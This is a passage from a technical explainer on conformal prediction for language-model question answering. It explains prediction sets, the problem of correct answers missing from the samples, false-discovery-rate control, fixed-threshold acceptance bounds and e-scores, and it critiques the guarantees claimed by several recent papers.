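The 90% is an average over questions, known as marginal coverage, and is not guaranteed for any individual question. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and their sets contain the right answer 98% of the time, while the sets for the hard questions contain it only 58% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90, but someone who asks only hard questions gets 58% coverage.

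Campos and colleagues explain that a guarantee for each individual question is impossible in this general setting. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs of this for arbitrary continuous distributions. A weaker guarantee is possible for groups defined in advance, such as history and science questions. Mondrian conformal prediction computes a separate threshold for each group, so every group needs enough calibration questions of its own.

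Coverage is also averaged over possible calibration sets, but in practice a team draws one set and keeps using its threshold. With 99 independent calibration questions and no tied scores, the threshold's long-run coverage has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets. With 1,000 questions, the size Campos and colleagues suggest for most purposes, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

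The guarantee also does not hold separately for sets of a particular size. If a set contains only France, the probability that France is right could be well above or below 90%, so accepting a single answer requires a different guarantee.

### How the signal affects set size

Even an uninformative score achieves 90% coverage. If every option in a four-option question gets a random score, each option passes the threshold about 90% of the time, so the average set contains about 3.6 of the four. A good score gives reference answers low nonconformity and wrong options high nonconformity, so a strict threshold excludes most of the wrong ones. The three kinds of signal can therefore be compared by average set size.

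In this invented example, a separate set of calibration scores determines the lowest value that each signal allows:

| Signal | France | Denmark | Norway | Lowest value allowed | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | France |
| Output agreement | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | France, Denmark, Norway |
| Share of rewordings giving the answer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | France, Norway |

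All three rules have the same guarantee, but self-evaluation gives the most useful set here. A fair comparison should average set size over many questions and check that coverage is similar, since a method can shrink its sets by missing more right answers. The signal should also be chosen on questions separate from the calibration set, because picking the signal that gives the smallest sets on the calibration questions makes the threshold depend on that choice and weakens the guarantee.

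Conformal sets built from a model's scores can be nearly as uninformative as sets built from random scores. In *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU's four-option questions at an error level of 5%. On clinical knowledge, the sets contained between 3.3 and 3.4 options on average, while random scores would give 3.8.

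### When the right answer is not among the samples

Free-text questions don't come with a list of possible answers, as multiple-choice questions do, so the usual substitute is to sample several answers from the model, group them by meaning and treat the groups as candidates. If none of the sampled answers is right, no threshold can put the right answer in the set.

Suppose that for 20 of the 99 calibration questions, none of the samples matches the reference. Those 20 reference answers get an infinite score, so the 90th smallest score is infinite too. The method then returns every sample for every question, but the sets contain the right answer only about 80% of the time.

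Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, measured how often this happens. Each model wrote five clarified versions of a question and gave ten answers to each. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with a 90% target:

| Dataset | Right answer among the 50 samples | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (ambiguous instructions) | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |
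| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |

In 16 of the 18 main combinations of model and dataset, coverage equalled the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer was right. It reached 90% in only two of the 18. Small sets can therefore be misleading, because they suggest little uncertainty. On SimpleQA, the average set contained fewer than two answers, but almost two-thirds of the sets did not contain a right answer.

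A better score can't help once the set already contains every sample. Azizi varied how much the score depended on disagreement within each clarified question, and across 30 combinations this changed the set size for only 3.6% of test questions on average. A larger model helped a little, raising the share of questions with a matching sample from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B. These are all fairly small models, and a stronger one would presumably miss fewer answers.

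*MiRD* (2026) splits the error into the risk that no sample is correct and the risk that the threshold removes all the correct samples. If the error limit is 10% and no sample is correct for 5% of questions, the threshold can remove all the correct samples for up to 5.3% of the remaining questions. If no sample is correct for more than 10% of questions, the limit cannot be met. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) therefore guarantees coverage only for error levels above a minimum, and *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) has a similar restriction.

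Azizi instead tries to identify questions that the model can answer. A classifier predicts from the question alone whether the samples will include a right answer, and the method calibrates separately on the questions that pass. If the samples lack a right answer for a share ρ of these questions, coverage among them is between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ, or 75% to 85% when α is 10% and ρ is 15%. Where the classifier was usable, average coverage was 74% on the questions it selected and 65% on all questions, against a target of 90%.

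### Sampling until a stopping rule is met

Instead of fixing the number of samples, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrate when to stop. If each sample had a known 60% chance of being France, three samples would include France 94% of the time. But the real chance is unknown and varies by question, so their method uses three thresholds:

1. Sample an answer. Discard it if its estimated quality is below one threshold or its similarity to an answer already in the set is above another.
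2. Otherwise, add it to the set and compute a confidence score for the whole set, such as the highest or total quality of its members.
3. Stop when this score reaches the last threshold, or after 20 samples.

To choose the thresholds, the method tries many combinations of them on the calibration questions and counts how often each one produces a set with no acceptable answer. It keeps the combinations whose failure count would be unlikely if their true error rate were above the target. This guarantees that, with 95% probability over the draw of the calibration set, the true error rate is at most the target.

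This guarantee is stronger than average coverage, so it allows fewer failures on the calibration questions. With 99 calibration questions and a 10% target, a single combination chosen in advance may fail on at most four, compared with nine under split conformal prediction. The proof also requires the questions to be independent draws from the same distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

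With LLaMA-13B on TriviaQA, the average error stayed within the target at the levels the method could reach. It cannot reach very low error levels because it draws at most 20 samples, which may not include the right answer. If no combination of thresholds passes the test, the method returns no set.

### Sample frequencies and inserted references

ConU (2024) bases its nonconformity score on agreement among the sampled answers, so it needs no token probabilities. *COPU* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and Azizi both describe ConU's coverage guarantee as conditional on the samples including a correct answer. Azizi dropped this condition and tested a simplified rule inspired by ConU on all questions. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the sets averaged 1.02 answers and had 77.8% coverage, out of a possible 81.1%. This was not a test of ConU itself, which uses different scores and a different set rule.

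COPU adds the reference answer to the candidates whenever the samples lack it. The model computes the probability of each candidate's tokens, and a softmax turns these into shares that sum to 1. If the probabilities are 0.6 for France and 0.2 each for Denmark and Norway, France's share is 0.43 and its nonconformity score, one minus that share, is 0.57. Five samples per question were enough. Across six models and four datasets, coverage ranged from 87.1% to 96.9% with a 90% target.

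But Wang and colleagues also add the reference answer to the samples for test questions when it is missing, which a system in use can't do. Their coverage measures how often the reference answer would score well enough to enter the set if someone supplied it. This is a fair way to test a score, but it doesn't solve the missing-answer problem. If the right answer is absent from the samples for 20% of users' questions, COPU's sets can contain it for at most 80% of questions.

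### Estimating the unseen probability

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani et al., 2025) adds a candidate called "everything else", which stands for all answers the model has not produced. A set that includes this candidate always counts as containing the right answer, so any coverage target is achievable if the questions are exchangeable. The aim is to include "everything else" as rarely as possible.

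To decide when it is needed, their method (CPQ) estimates the probability of an unseen answer with the Good–Turing formula, which divides the number of answers seen exactly once by the number of samples. The five Normandy samples include Denmark and Norway once each, so the estimate is 2/5 = 0.4. Splitting the remaining 0.6 in proportion to the sample counts gives France 0.36 and Denmark and Norway 0.12 each.

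The nonconformity score is 1 minus the probability for a sampled answer and 2 minus the probability for "everything else". France scores 0.64, Denmark and Norway each score 0.88, and "everything else" scores 1.6. With a threshold of 0.9, the set contains all three countries. It would include "everything else" only if the threshold were at least 1.6.

CPQ also decides how many answers to sample. It stops when it estimates that one more sample would reduce the unseen probability only slightly. The estimated reduction is 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of answers seen exactly twice and t is the number of samples. For Normandy, N₂ is 0, so the estimated reduction is zero even though the estimated unseen probability is 0.4. Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are difficult with very few samples. A bad estimate doesn't break the coverage guarantee, but it makes the sets less informative.

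They compared CPQ with Conformal Language Modeling and with SCOPE-Gen, a later variant from *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (2024). They added "everything else" to both rivals and gave CPQ the same average number of samples. The last three columns show how often the sets included "everything else":

| Task | Target coverage | Conformal Language Modeling | SCOPE-Gen | CPQ |
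|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

CPQ did best on all three tasks, though the other methods were not designed for this extra candidate. The unseen probability covers only answers the model might generate, and the correct answer may be one it would almost never generate. If every sampled answer for Walter Matthau's first film is "The Gangster", no answer appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero even though the correct answer is missing.

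Azizi's results on factual questions suggest that this is a serious weakness. The Good–Turing estimate had an AUROC of only 0.550 for detecting questions where no sampled answer was right, compared with 0.780 for a detector trained on labelled questions. CPQ's calibration rule abstained on 85% of questions, but the right answer was missing in only 38% of those cases. Noorani and colleagues tested mainly reasoning tasks, where a model's answers may vary more when it can't solve the problem.

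### A single threshold

Conf-Gen, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues' framework, also samples until a stopping rule is met, but calibrates only one threshold. It sets this threshold to the smallest value at which the success rate on the calibration questions is at least (n + 1)/n times the target. For 99 questions and a 90% target, that is 100/99 × 0.9 = 0.909, or 90 successes out of 99, the same count as in split conformal prediction.

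The guarantee requires that the questions be exchangeable, that a higher threshold not lower the expected success rate, and that the most cautious setting always meet the target. When the right answer may be missing, the last condition can hold only if the output may include "abstain" and abstaining counts as a success. Conf-Gen therefore handles missing answers much as CPQ does, by counting an uninformative output as covered.

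On TriviaQA with LLaMA-13B, Conf-Gen returned fewer answers than Conformal Language Modeling for most target levels and needed fewer samples. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues attribute this to replacing several conservatively calibrated thresholds with one. Part of the difference probably comes from Conf-Gen's weaker guarantee, which covers only average success over calibration sets.

### Scores with and without token probabilities

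Wang and colleagues compared four methods on TriviaQA with Llama 2 7B. LofreeCP (2024) uses sample frequency and similarity in meaning instead of token probabilities. Top-K returns the first K answers and is not conformal.

| Method | Token probabilities | Coverage, 75% target | Set size | Coverage, 70% target | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | Yes | 76.6% | 5.32 | 72.3% | 2.46 |
| Conformal Language Modeling | Yes | 76.5% | 2.26 | 71.5% | 1.42 |
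| COPU | Yes | 74.5% | 1.47 | 70.0% | 1.15 |
| LofreeCP | No | 64.6% | 3.14 | 64.4% | 3.13 |

The method without token probabilities had much worse results, with larger sets and lower coverage. Its coverage stayed between 64.0% and 64.9% at all eight targets from 68% to 75%, which is the pattern that missing answers would produce, and COPU had the missing answers added. The table is therefore weak evidence about whether token probabilities make a better score.

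Quach and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they changed the score within one method. Averaged over the error levels tested on TriviaQA, sets scored by token probabilities were less than half the size of sets scored by counting samples. However, the counting version did not remove duplicates. A version that did remove them produced sets of similar size to those from token probabilities, but drew more unnecessary samples. Removing duplicates therefore accounted for most of the reduction in set size, while token probabilities mainly helped determine when to stop sampling.

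### Using variability to rank candidates

The signals can also improve the ranking of candidates. Zeng and colleagues paraphrase the prompt several times, score every candidate under each paraphrase, and record how consistently each candidate ranks near the top. This consistency determines the candidate's r-value, which replaces the usual nonconformity score.

Suppose a judge rates three answers out of 10. Answer A always gets 7, B gets 10 with half of the paraphrases and 4 with the rest, and C always gets 6. A and B both average 7, but A is always in the top two, while B comes last half the time. The r-value therefore ranks A ahead of B. Breaking ties this way is useful when a judge gives whole-number ratings, since many answers get the same rating.

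For the Llama model on MMLU, the average set size fell only slightly, from 2.865 to 2.754 in marketing and from 3.422 to 3.307 in clinical knowledge, two of the subjects with more variability. In most subjects, the method did about as well as averaging the scores over paraphrases. MMLU questions have only four options, so there is little ranking to improve. For an image model choosing among ImageNet's many labels, the average set shrank much more, from 10.1 to 5.7. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that better ranking doesn't solve the problem of unlimited possible answers in free text.

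Their rule includes only candidates strictly below the threshold, whereas the proof by ranks also includes those exactly at it. When r-values are often tied, as they can be with four options, the strict rule's coverage may fall below the guaranteed level.

*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) computes an uncertainty score for the whole question. The method groups sampled answers by their embeddings, allowing each answer to belong partly to several groups, and divides the entropy of the groups by its maximum. It then raises this score if the groups look fragile, for instance because the largest one is small or its members differ a lot. Calibration produces a cutoff for deciding whether to answer and a set of sampled answers to show the user.

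In their example, nine of ten samples give Sydney as the capital of Australia and one gives Canberra. Partial membership turns the shares into 0.87 and 0.13, and the uncertainty is 0.55, just under the cutoff of 0.58. The adjustment multiplies the odds (0.55/0.45) by about 1.3. This raises the uncertainty to 0.62, so the system declines to answer. But the adjustment depends only on how the answers are arranged, not on which one is right. If nine samples had said Canberra and one Sydney in a similar arrangement, the system would have rejected a correct majority.

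Karimi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.88 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.65 for the entropy of the token probabilities. Ordinary semantic entropy would be a more demanding baseline for the adjustment. Their match labels also come from embedding similarity, so errors in the embeddings can affect both the score and the labels.

### Deleting doubtful claims from a long answer

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply the same idea to the claims within one long answer. A model splits the answer into claims and gives each a confidence score, and the method deletes every claim that scores at or below a threshold. One way to set the threshold is to take the highest score of any false claim in each of 99 calibration answers and use the 90th smallest of these values. In the earlier example about Normandy, the claims scored 0.71 (it is in France),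 0.45 (William the Conqueror was its duke) and 0.38 (it borders Denmark). A threshold of 0.40 would delete only the false claim about Denmark, and 0.50 would also delete the true claim about William. If the questions are exchangeable, at least 90% of the shortened answers contain no false claims on average. An answer with every claim deleted counts as a success, so a poor confidence score leads to very short answers, just as it leads to large sets when the method returns whole answers.

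## Accepting single answers with a bounded error rate

A set can contain the right answer and still leave the user to find it. When Gui and colleagues ran Conformal Language Modeling on TriviaQA with Llama 2 13B, more than 40% of the sets held at least four different answers. For nearly 30% of the questions, fewer than a fifth of the answers in the set were acceptable. For a question about the name of the brothel in *The Best Little Whorehouse in Texas*, the set contained the right answer, "chicken ranch", along with three versions of "Miss Mona's".

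Gui and colleagues' method, Conformal Alignment, accepts or rejects one answer per question. A person can then deal with the rejected answers. The method limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of wrong answers among those accepted. That share counts as zero if the method accepts nothing, so rejecting every answer always meets the limit. Gui and colleagues therefore also report power, the expected share of right answers that the method accepts.

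### Scoring the answers

For each question, Gui and colleagues sample 20 answers and treat the first as the model's answer. They then compute 13 features:

| Their name for the group | Features |
|---|---|
| Self-evaluation likelihood | P(True), from a prompt that also lists some "brainstormed ideas" |
| Input uncertainty scores | Lexical similarity, number of meaning groups, semantic entropy |
| Output confidence scores | Sum of eigenvalues, degree and eccentricity, each computed with three similarity measures |

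The three similarity measures are entailment, absence of contradiction, and Jaccard similarity. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. "It is in France" and "It is in Denmark" share three of their five distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.6.

The input uncertainty scores, like the output confidence scores, compare answers to a single wording of the question, so none of the 13 features measures how much the answer changes when the question is reworded. A team could add the share of rewordings that produce the same answer as a feature, because the guarantee holds for any features.

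A classifier trained on match labels combines the features into a score. Gui and colleagues tried logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forests and XGBoost. They recommend using about 20% of the labelled questions to tune the features and 30% to 50% to train the classifier. The rest form the calibration set.

### From a score to a p-value

Each new answer gets a conformal p-value, which depends on how many wrong calibration answers score at least as high. With n calibration answers,

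p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers with an equal or higher score)/(n + 1).

Suppose "France" scores 0.71, as in the logistic regression example, and four of the 99 calibration answers are wrong and score at least 0.71. The p-value for "France" is then (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05.

For conformal sets, a low p-value removed a candidate, because the hypothesis under test was that the candidate was right. Here the hypothesis is that the answer is wrong, so a low p-value is a reason to accept the answer. By the same rank argument, the probability that a new answer is wrong and has a p-value of t or less is at most t.

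The 5% is calculated over all 99 calibration answers, most of which may score below 0.71, so the chance that France is wrong could be higher. If 20 of the 99 score at least 0.71 and four of those are wrong, the error rate among answers scoring that high is about 20%.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg step

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure turns the p-values into decisions for a whole batch. It sorts the p-values of the m new answers and finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most αk/m, where α is the FDR limit. It then accepts the k answers with the smallest p-values. Here are five new answers, with France third:

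| k | p-value | Largest p-value allowed at 10% | Largest p-value allowed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 3 (France) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Three answers, including France, qualify under a 10% limit, and two qualify under a 5% limit. If every answer with a p-value of at most 0.05 is accepted, the five new answers will include, on average, at most 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 wrong answers that are accepted. Three answers have p-values that low, so the estimated share of errors among them is 0.25/3, or 8.3%, which is below 10% but above 5%. For the top two answers, the cutoff is 0.02 and the estimate is 5 × 0.02/2 = 5%, which meets the 5% limit.

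Whether the procedure accepts the answer about France therefore depends on the other answers in the batch. If their p-values were all 0.30 or more, the France answer would be the only one to qualify at 0.05, and the estimated share of errors would be 25%. The procedure would then reject that answer at both limits, even though its score had not changed.

The calibration set must also be large enough for the batch, because no p-value can be below 1/(n + 1). With 30 calibration answers, the lowest possible p-value is 0.032. For a batch of 500 and a 5% limit, the procedure must accept at least 323 answers or none. With 600 calibration answers, it can accept as few as 17.

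### What the FDR limit promises

The FDR is an average over calibration sets and batches, so the share of errors among the accepted answers in a single batch can be much higher. If one of the three accepted answers above is wrong, that share is 33%. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) adds upper bounds on the actual share of errors that hold for every cutoff at once, so a user can compare several selections from the same batch.

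Very small batches make the FDR misleading. Suppose a service treats each question as a batch of one. It accepts any answer with a p-value of at most α, and the FDR is the probability that an answer is both wrong and accepted. With a 10% limit, 1,000 questions could produce 300 accepted answers, of which 100 are wrong. The FDR is 10% because the 700 rejected answers count as batches with no errors, but a third of the accepted answers are wrong.

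The marginal FDR instead divides the expected number of wrong accepted answers by the expected number of accepted answers, which gives 33% in this example. It is closer to what most users of such a service would want to limit. But Gui and colleagues point out that no method can control it if every answer is wrong, because any rule that ever accepts an answer then has a marginal FDR of 100%.

### Results on question answering

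Gui and colleagues tested OPT-13B, an open model from 2022, and Llama 2 13B on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. They used test batches of 500 questions and repeated each experiment 500 times. The average share of wrong answers stayed within every limit from 5% to 95%.

Power depended heavily on the model. On TriviaQA with a 5% limit, the method accepted about half of Llama's right answers and almost none of OPT's. About half of OPT's answers were wrong, compared with at most a quarter of Llama's, so the method had more wrong answers to exclude for OPT. A few hundred labelled questions were enough for fairly high power, and more labels mainly made the results less variable.

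A comparison rule accepted every answer whose P(True) was at least 1 − α, treating P(True) as a calibrated probability. This rule exceeded the error limit and still accepted fewer of the right answers. The high error rate shows that P(True) was overconfident, and the low acceptance of right answers suggests that it also ranked the answers poorly.

To compare the features, Gui and colleagues trained a classifier on one feature at a time, using 2,000 labelled questions. Degree and eccentricity with Jaccard similarity had the most power. P(True) and the number of meaning groups had the least. The number of groups also contributed almost nothing when the classifier used all the features, which fits its poor results in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

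Jaccard similarity may have done well partly because of how the answers were labeled. An answer counted as right if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was at least 0.3, so both the labels and the best features depended on shared words. In one example, the reference was "KitKat" and Llama answered "Kit Kat Klub". The two share no whole word, so the answer was labeled 0, or wrong. The method accepted it because its score of 0.505 was above that run's cutoff of 0.388, and this counted as an error even though the answer was correct.

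In an experiment on chest X-ray reports, a generated report counted as correct if a classifier found that it matched a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 medical observations. Jaccard features again had the most power, although these labels did not measure word overlap directly, which suggests that the choice of labels does not fully explain the features' advantage. The low rank of self-evaluation may not apply to current models, since both language models are old and other tests have found self-evaluation more useful than agreement on some datasets.

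### A fixed threshold with a high-probability bound

Conformal Alignment needs a batch of answers, but many systems must decide about each answer as soon as they produce it. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) sets a single uncertainty threshold in advance and accepts every later answer whose uncertainty falls below it. It aims to guarantee, with 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, that the long-run error rate among accepted answers is at most α. Like Conformal Language Modeling, it assumes that questions are independent draws from one source.

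Suppose m calibration answers pass a given threshold and w of them are wrong. The observed error rate, w/m, could be below the true rate by chance, so COIN uses the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. This is the highest true error rate at which the probability of w or fewer errors is at least 5%.

If the true error rate is R, the probability that all m accepted answers are right is (1 − R)ᵐ. At R = 5%, this is 0.051 for 58 answers and 0.048 for 59. Ruling out a true error rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence therefore takes at least 59 accepted answers with no errors.

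Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, the observed error rate plus √(ln 20/(2m)) at 95% confidence. It is much looser when errors are rare. The table gives the number of accepted calibration answers needed to bring each bound down to 5%:

| Errors observed | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 600 |
| 1 | 93 | 639 |
| 2 | 124 | 677 |
| 3 | 153 | 715 |

These figures count only answers that pass the threshold. If 30% pass, getting 59 accepted answers takes about 200 calibration questions. Three errors among 153 accepted answers is an observed error rate of only 2%, so when the calibration set is small, the observed rate must be well below the bound.

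### Choosing the threshold

The 95% confidence applies to one threshold chosen in advance. Trying hundreds of thresholds and keeping the loosest one that passes creates many more chances for a bound to be low by luck. COIN argues that no correction for multiple attempts is necessary because the error rate normally rises as the threshold loosens.

The published formula requires the bound to be at most α at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one. Applied literally, the formula would reject every answer at any useful α, because the strictest thresholds accept too few calibration answers to give a low bound. With one accepted answer and no errors, for example, the upper bound is 95%.

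A safe version uses a list of thresholds fixed before looking at the calibration labels. It starts at one strict enough to have few errors but loose enough to accept, say, 100 calibration answers. It then loosens the threshold one step at a time, stops the first time the bound exceeds α, and keeps the last threshold that passed. The procedure can choose a threshold whose error rate exceeds α only if the first such threshold on the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. This holds even if the error rate does not rise steadily as the threshold loosens.

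### How much COIN accepts

Wang and colleagues tested COIN on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA with five language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The average error rate stayed below the target. For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA with a 15% target, it was 12.6% with half of the data used for calibration and 10.2% with a tenth. A smaller calibration set makes the upper bound looser, so COIN accepts fewer answers.

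COIN also reports much higher power, meaning the share of right answers accepted, than Conformal Alignment. For Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA at a 15% error target, the reported power was 85% for COIN and 49% for Conformal Alignment. But the paper set a method's power to zero in every trial where its test error exceeded the target. A method that controls only its average error, as Conformal Alignment does, will exceed the target in roughly half of the trials if it uses its full error allowance. Conformal Alignment's reported power could therefore be almost half the share of right answers it actually accepted.

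Another result suggests that the scoring matters. At a 25% target for Vicuna-13B, COIN had a power of 0.92 with Hoeffding's bound and 0.79 with Clopper–Pearson. Hoeffding's bound is never lower than Clopper–Pearson's at the same confidence level, so it can't allow a looser threshold on the same data. The Clopper–Pearson version probably had lower power because its error rate ran closer to the target, exceeded it more often and lost it more trials.

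COIN's correctness labels are another weakness. Its main experiments on TriviaQA count an answer as right if its embedding similarity to the reference is at least 0.7. In Hoche and colleagues' tests, a general-purpose embedding separated matching from contradictory pairs poorly, so the error rate that COIN controls in these experiments may differ a lot from the true error rate.

### Controlling the average error at a fixed threshold

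Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, try to avoid the large safety margin of a high-probability bound. Their method chooses the loosest threshold at which

errors + 1 ≤ α × accepted calibration answers.

At a 5% error limit, LEC needs 20 accepted answers if none is wrong, compared with 59 for Clopper–Pearson. If three are wrong, LEC needs 80 instead of 153.

This table shows the resulting power on TriviaQA with a 5% limit, averaged over 500 random splits of the data. "None" means the method found no usable threshold.

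| Model | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson | LEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Vicuna-7B | None | None | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

LEC accepted more in each case where any method worked, and its average error stayed just within the limit. For Qwen2.5-3B at a 10% limit, the average error was 9.9% for LEC and 8.8% for Clopper–Pearson. No method helped Vicuna-7B at the 5% limit, probably because too many of its wrong answers had low uncertainty.

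LEC's theorem, which states that an accepted answer is wrong with probability at most α if the questions are exchangeable, fails in a simple case. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, the score is unrelated to correctness, and α is 10%. Then 20% of accepted answers will be wrong at any threshold, so LEC could meet the limit only by never accepting an answer. But it will accept some answers whenever the ten highest-ranked calibration answers are all right, which happens 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time.

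The usual conformal proof requires the loss on each question to move in only one direction as the threshold increases. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, explain that the loss used here doesn't meet this requirement, because it rises when one more wrong answer is accepted and falls when one more right answer is. LEC's results show that it can work well with an informative score, but they don't guarantee that it will work with an untested score.

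LEC also extends to two models. If the first model's answer fails its threshold, the system sends the question to the second model and applies a separate threshold to that answer. At a 5% error limit on CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-3B alone had 20.3% of its answers accepted, and sending the remaining questions to Llama 3.1 8B raised the acceptance rate to 33.9%. Llama alone reached about 33.4%, so the main benefit was that the smaller model handled half of the accepted answers. The two thresholds have to be set together, because setting each one separately at the same limit caused the combined system to exceed it.

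### Asymptotic risk calibration and UniCR

Lin and Dong's own method, A-CRC-QA, from August 2026, gives a weaker guarantee because its error limit holds only as the number of calibration questions grows without bound. It uses a condition like LEC's, but requires every stricter threshold to satisfy it too, so that a single threshold can't pass by chance.

They compared the methods on CoQA with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 100 random splits and a target error rate of 15%. The figures below are averages over the two models. The last column shows how often the test error exceeded the target.

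| Method | Answers accepted | Error rate | Splits above target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.6% | 16.4% | 64% |
| LEC | 49.5% | 14.8% | 26% |
| A-CRC-QA | 46.2% | 14.3% | 13% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 39.1% | 12.4% | 3% |
| Hoeffding | 33.3% | 11.0% | 1% |

The order is plausible, since the methods with stronger guarantees accept fewer answers. But the printed rule for A-CRC-QA has the same problem as COIN's formula. At a 15% target, each right answer lowers the running total by 0.15, and the total must fall to about −0.85 at every threshold. At the strictest threshold, this can't happen unless at least six right answers tie for the best score. The experiments accepted almost half of the answers, so they probably used a different rule.

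The comparison with LEC is also hard to believe. Without the requirement about stricter thresholds, A-CRC-QA is almost the same rule as LEC, with 0.85 in place of 1, yet that version reportedly exceeded the target in 65% of splits, compared with 26% for LEC. These results are therefore weak evidence for choosing A-CRC-QA over either LEC or Clopper–Pearson.

*Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, by Oehri, Rossi and colleagues (2025), presents UniCR, which combines token probabilities, agreement between samples, support from retrieved documents and results from tools such as code tests. A small classifier turns these into a probability that the answer is correct, and the system answers if it is above a threshold. The reported error rate was between 4.8% and 5.3% for a 5% target, but the paper does not name the language models tested.

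UniCR's formula for the threshold also appears to be reversed. It uses only the incorrect answers in the calibration set, and at a 5% level it sets the threshold so low that about 95% of them pass. Reversing the formula would let through only 5% of incorrect answers, but still would not limit the error rate among accepted answers. For example, if 500 of 1,000 answers are incorrect, 25 of those would pass, and if only 50 correct answers also passed, a third of the accepted answers would be incorrect. UniCR's way of combining evidence may still be useful with a threshold from one of the other methods.

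### Choosing the error level after seeing the results

These guarantees all require choosing the error level before seeing the scores. Suppose someone plans to accept answers with p-values of at most 0.10, sees that the best answer has a p-value of 0.01, and reports it as accepted at the 1% level. The guarantee for a fixed 1% level does not cover this, because the user chose the level to match the p-value.

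Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2026), in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, measure the problem with size distortion. This is the average of a quantity that equals 1 divided by the user's chosen error level when the user accepts a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. If the user fixes the level in advance, the average is at most 1. An error at a level of 1% counts as 100, so such errors must be very rare to keep the average within that limit.

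P-values can fail this test badly. Suppose every answer is wrong, there are 99 calibration answers, and the user always sets the level equal to the new answer's p-value. The p-value is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, so the average distortion is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 = 5.2.

An e-score replaces the count of higher-scoring wrong answers with a sum. Let f be a number that is higher for answers more likely to be right, such as the odds p/(1 − p) from a classifier. With one answer per calibration question,

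e-score = (f of the new answer + sum of f over the wrong calibration answers)/((n + 1) × f of the new answer).

As with p-values, lower e-scores favour the answer. France's probability of 0.71 gives odds of 2.45. If the odds of the wrong calibration answers add up to 22, France's e-score is (2.45 + 22)/(100 × 2.45) = 0.10, twice its p-value of 0.05.

We can see why this works by giving each of the 100 questions a value of f if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the questions are exchangeable, each one's expected share of the total is at most 1/100. For a wrong new answer, 1 divided by the e-score equals 100 times its share, so the average distortion is at most 1 even if the user always chooses the lowest level that accepts the answer.

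Dhillon and colleagues tested this on step-by-step math solutions in which human experts had marked the first mistake, and on responses that GPT-4 had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Size distortion stayed at or below 1 with e-scores, but exceeded 1 with p-values whenever any responses were accepted. The two methods ranked responses about equally well, but fewer correct responses were accepted with e-scores at the same nominal level.

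An e-score, like a single p-value, limits how often an answer is both wrong and accepted, but not the share of errors among accepted answers. For batches, *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) combines e-values, the reciprocals of e-scores, with a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to estimate the share of errors for each possible number of accepted answers.

Suppose five new answers have e-scores of 0.02, 0.025, 0.10, 0.50 and 1, with France third again. The estimate for accepting the top k is 5 times the kth e-score, divided by k. This is 6% for the top two answers and 17% for the top three. The user can see both figures before deciding whether including France is worth the extra risk. The actual share of errors divided by the chosen estimate averages at most 1, so the estimates are only an approximate upper limit on the FDR.

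### Which method to use
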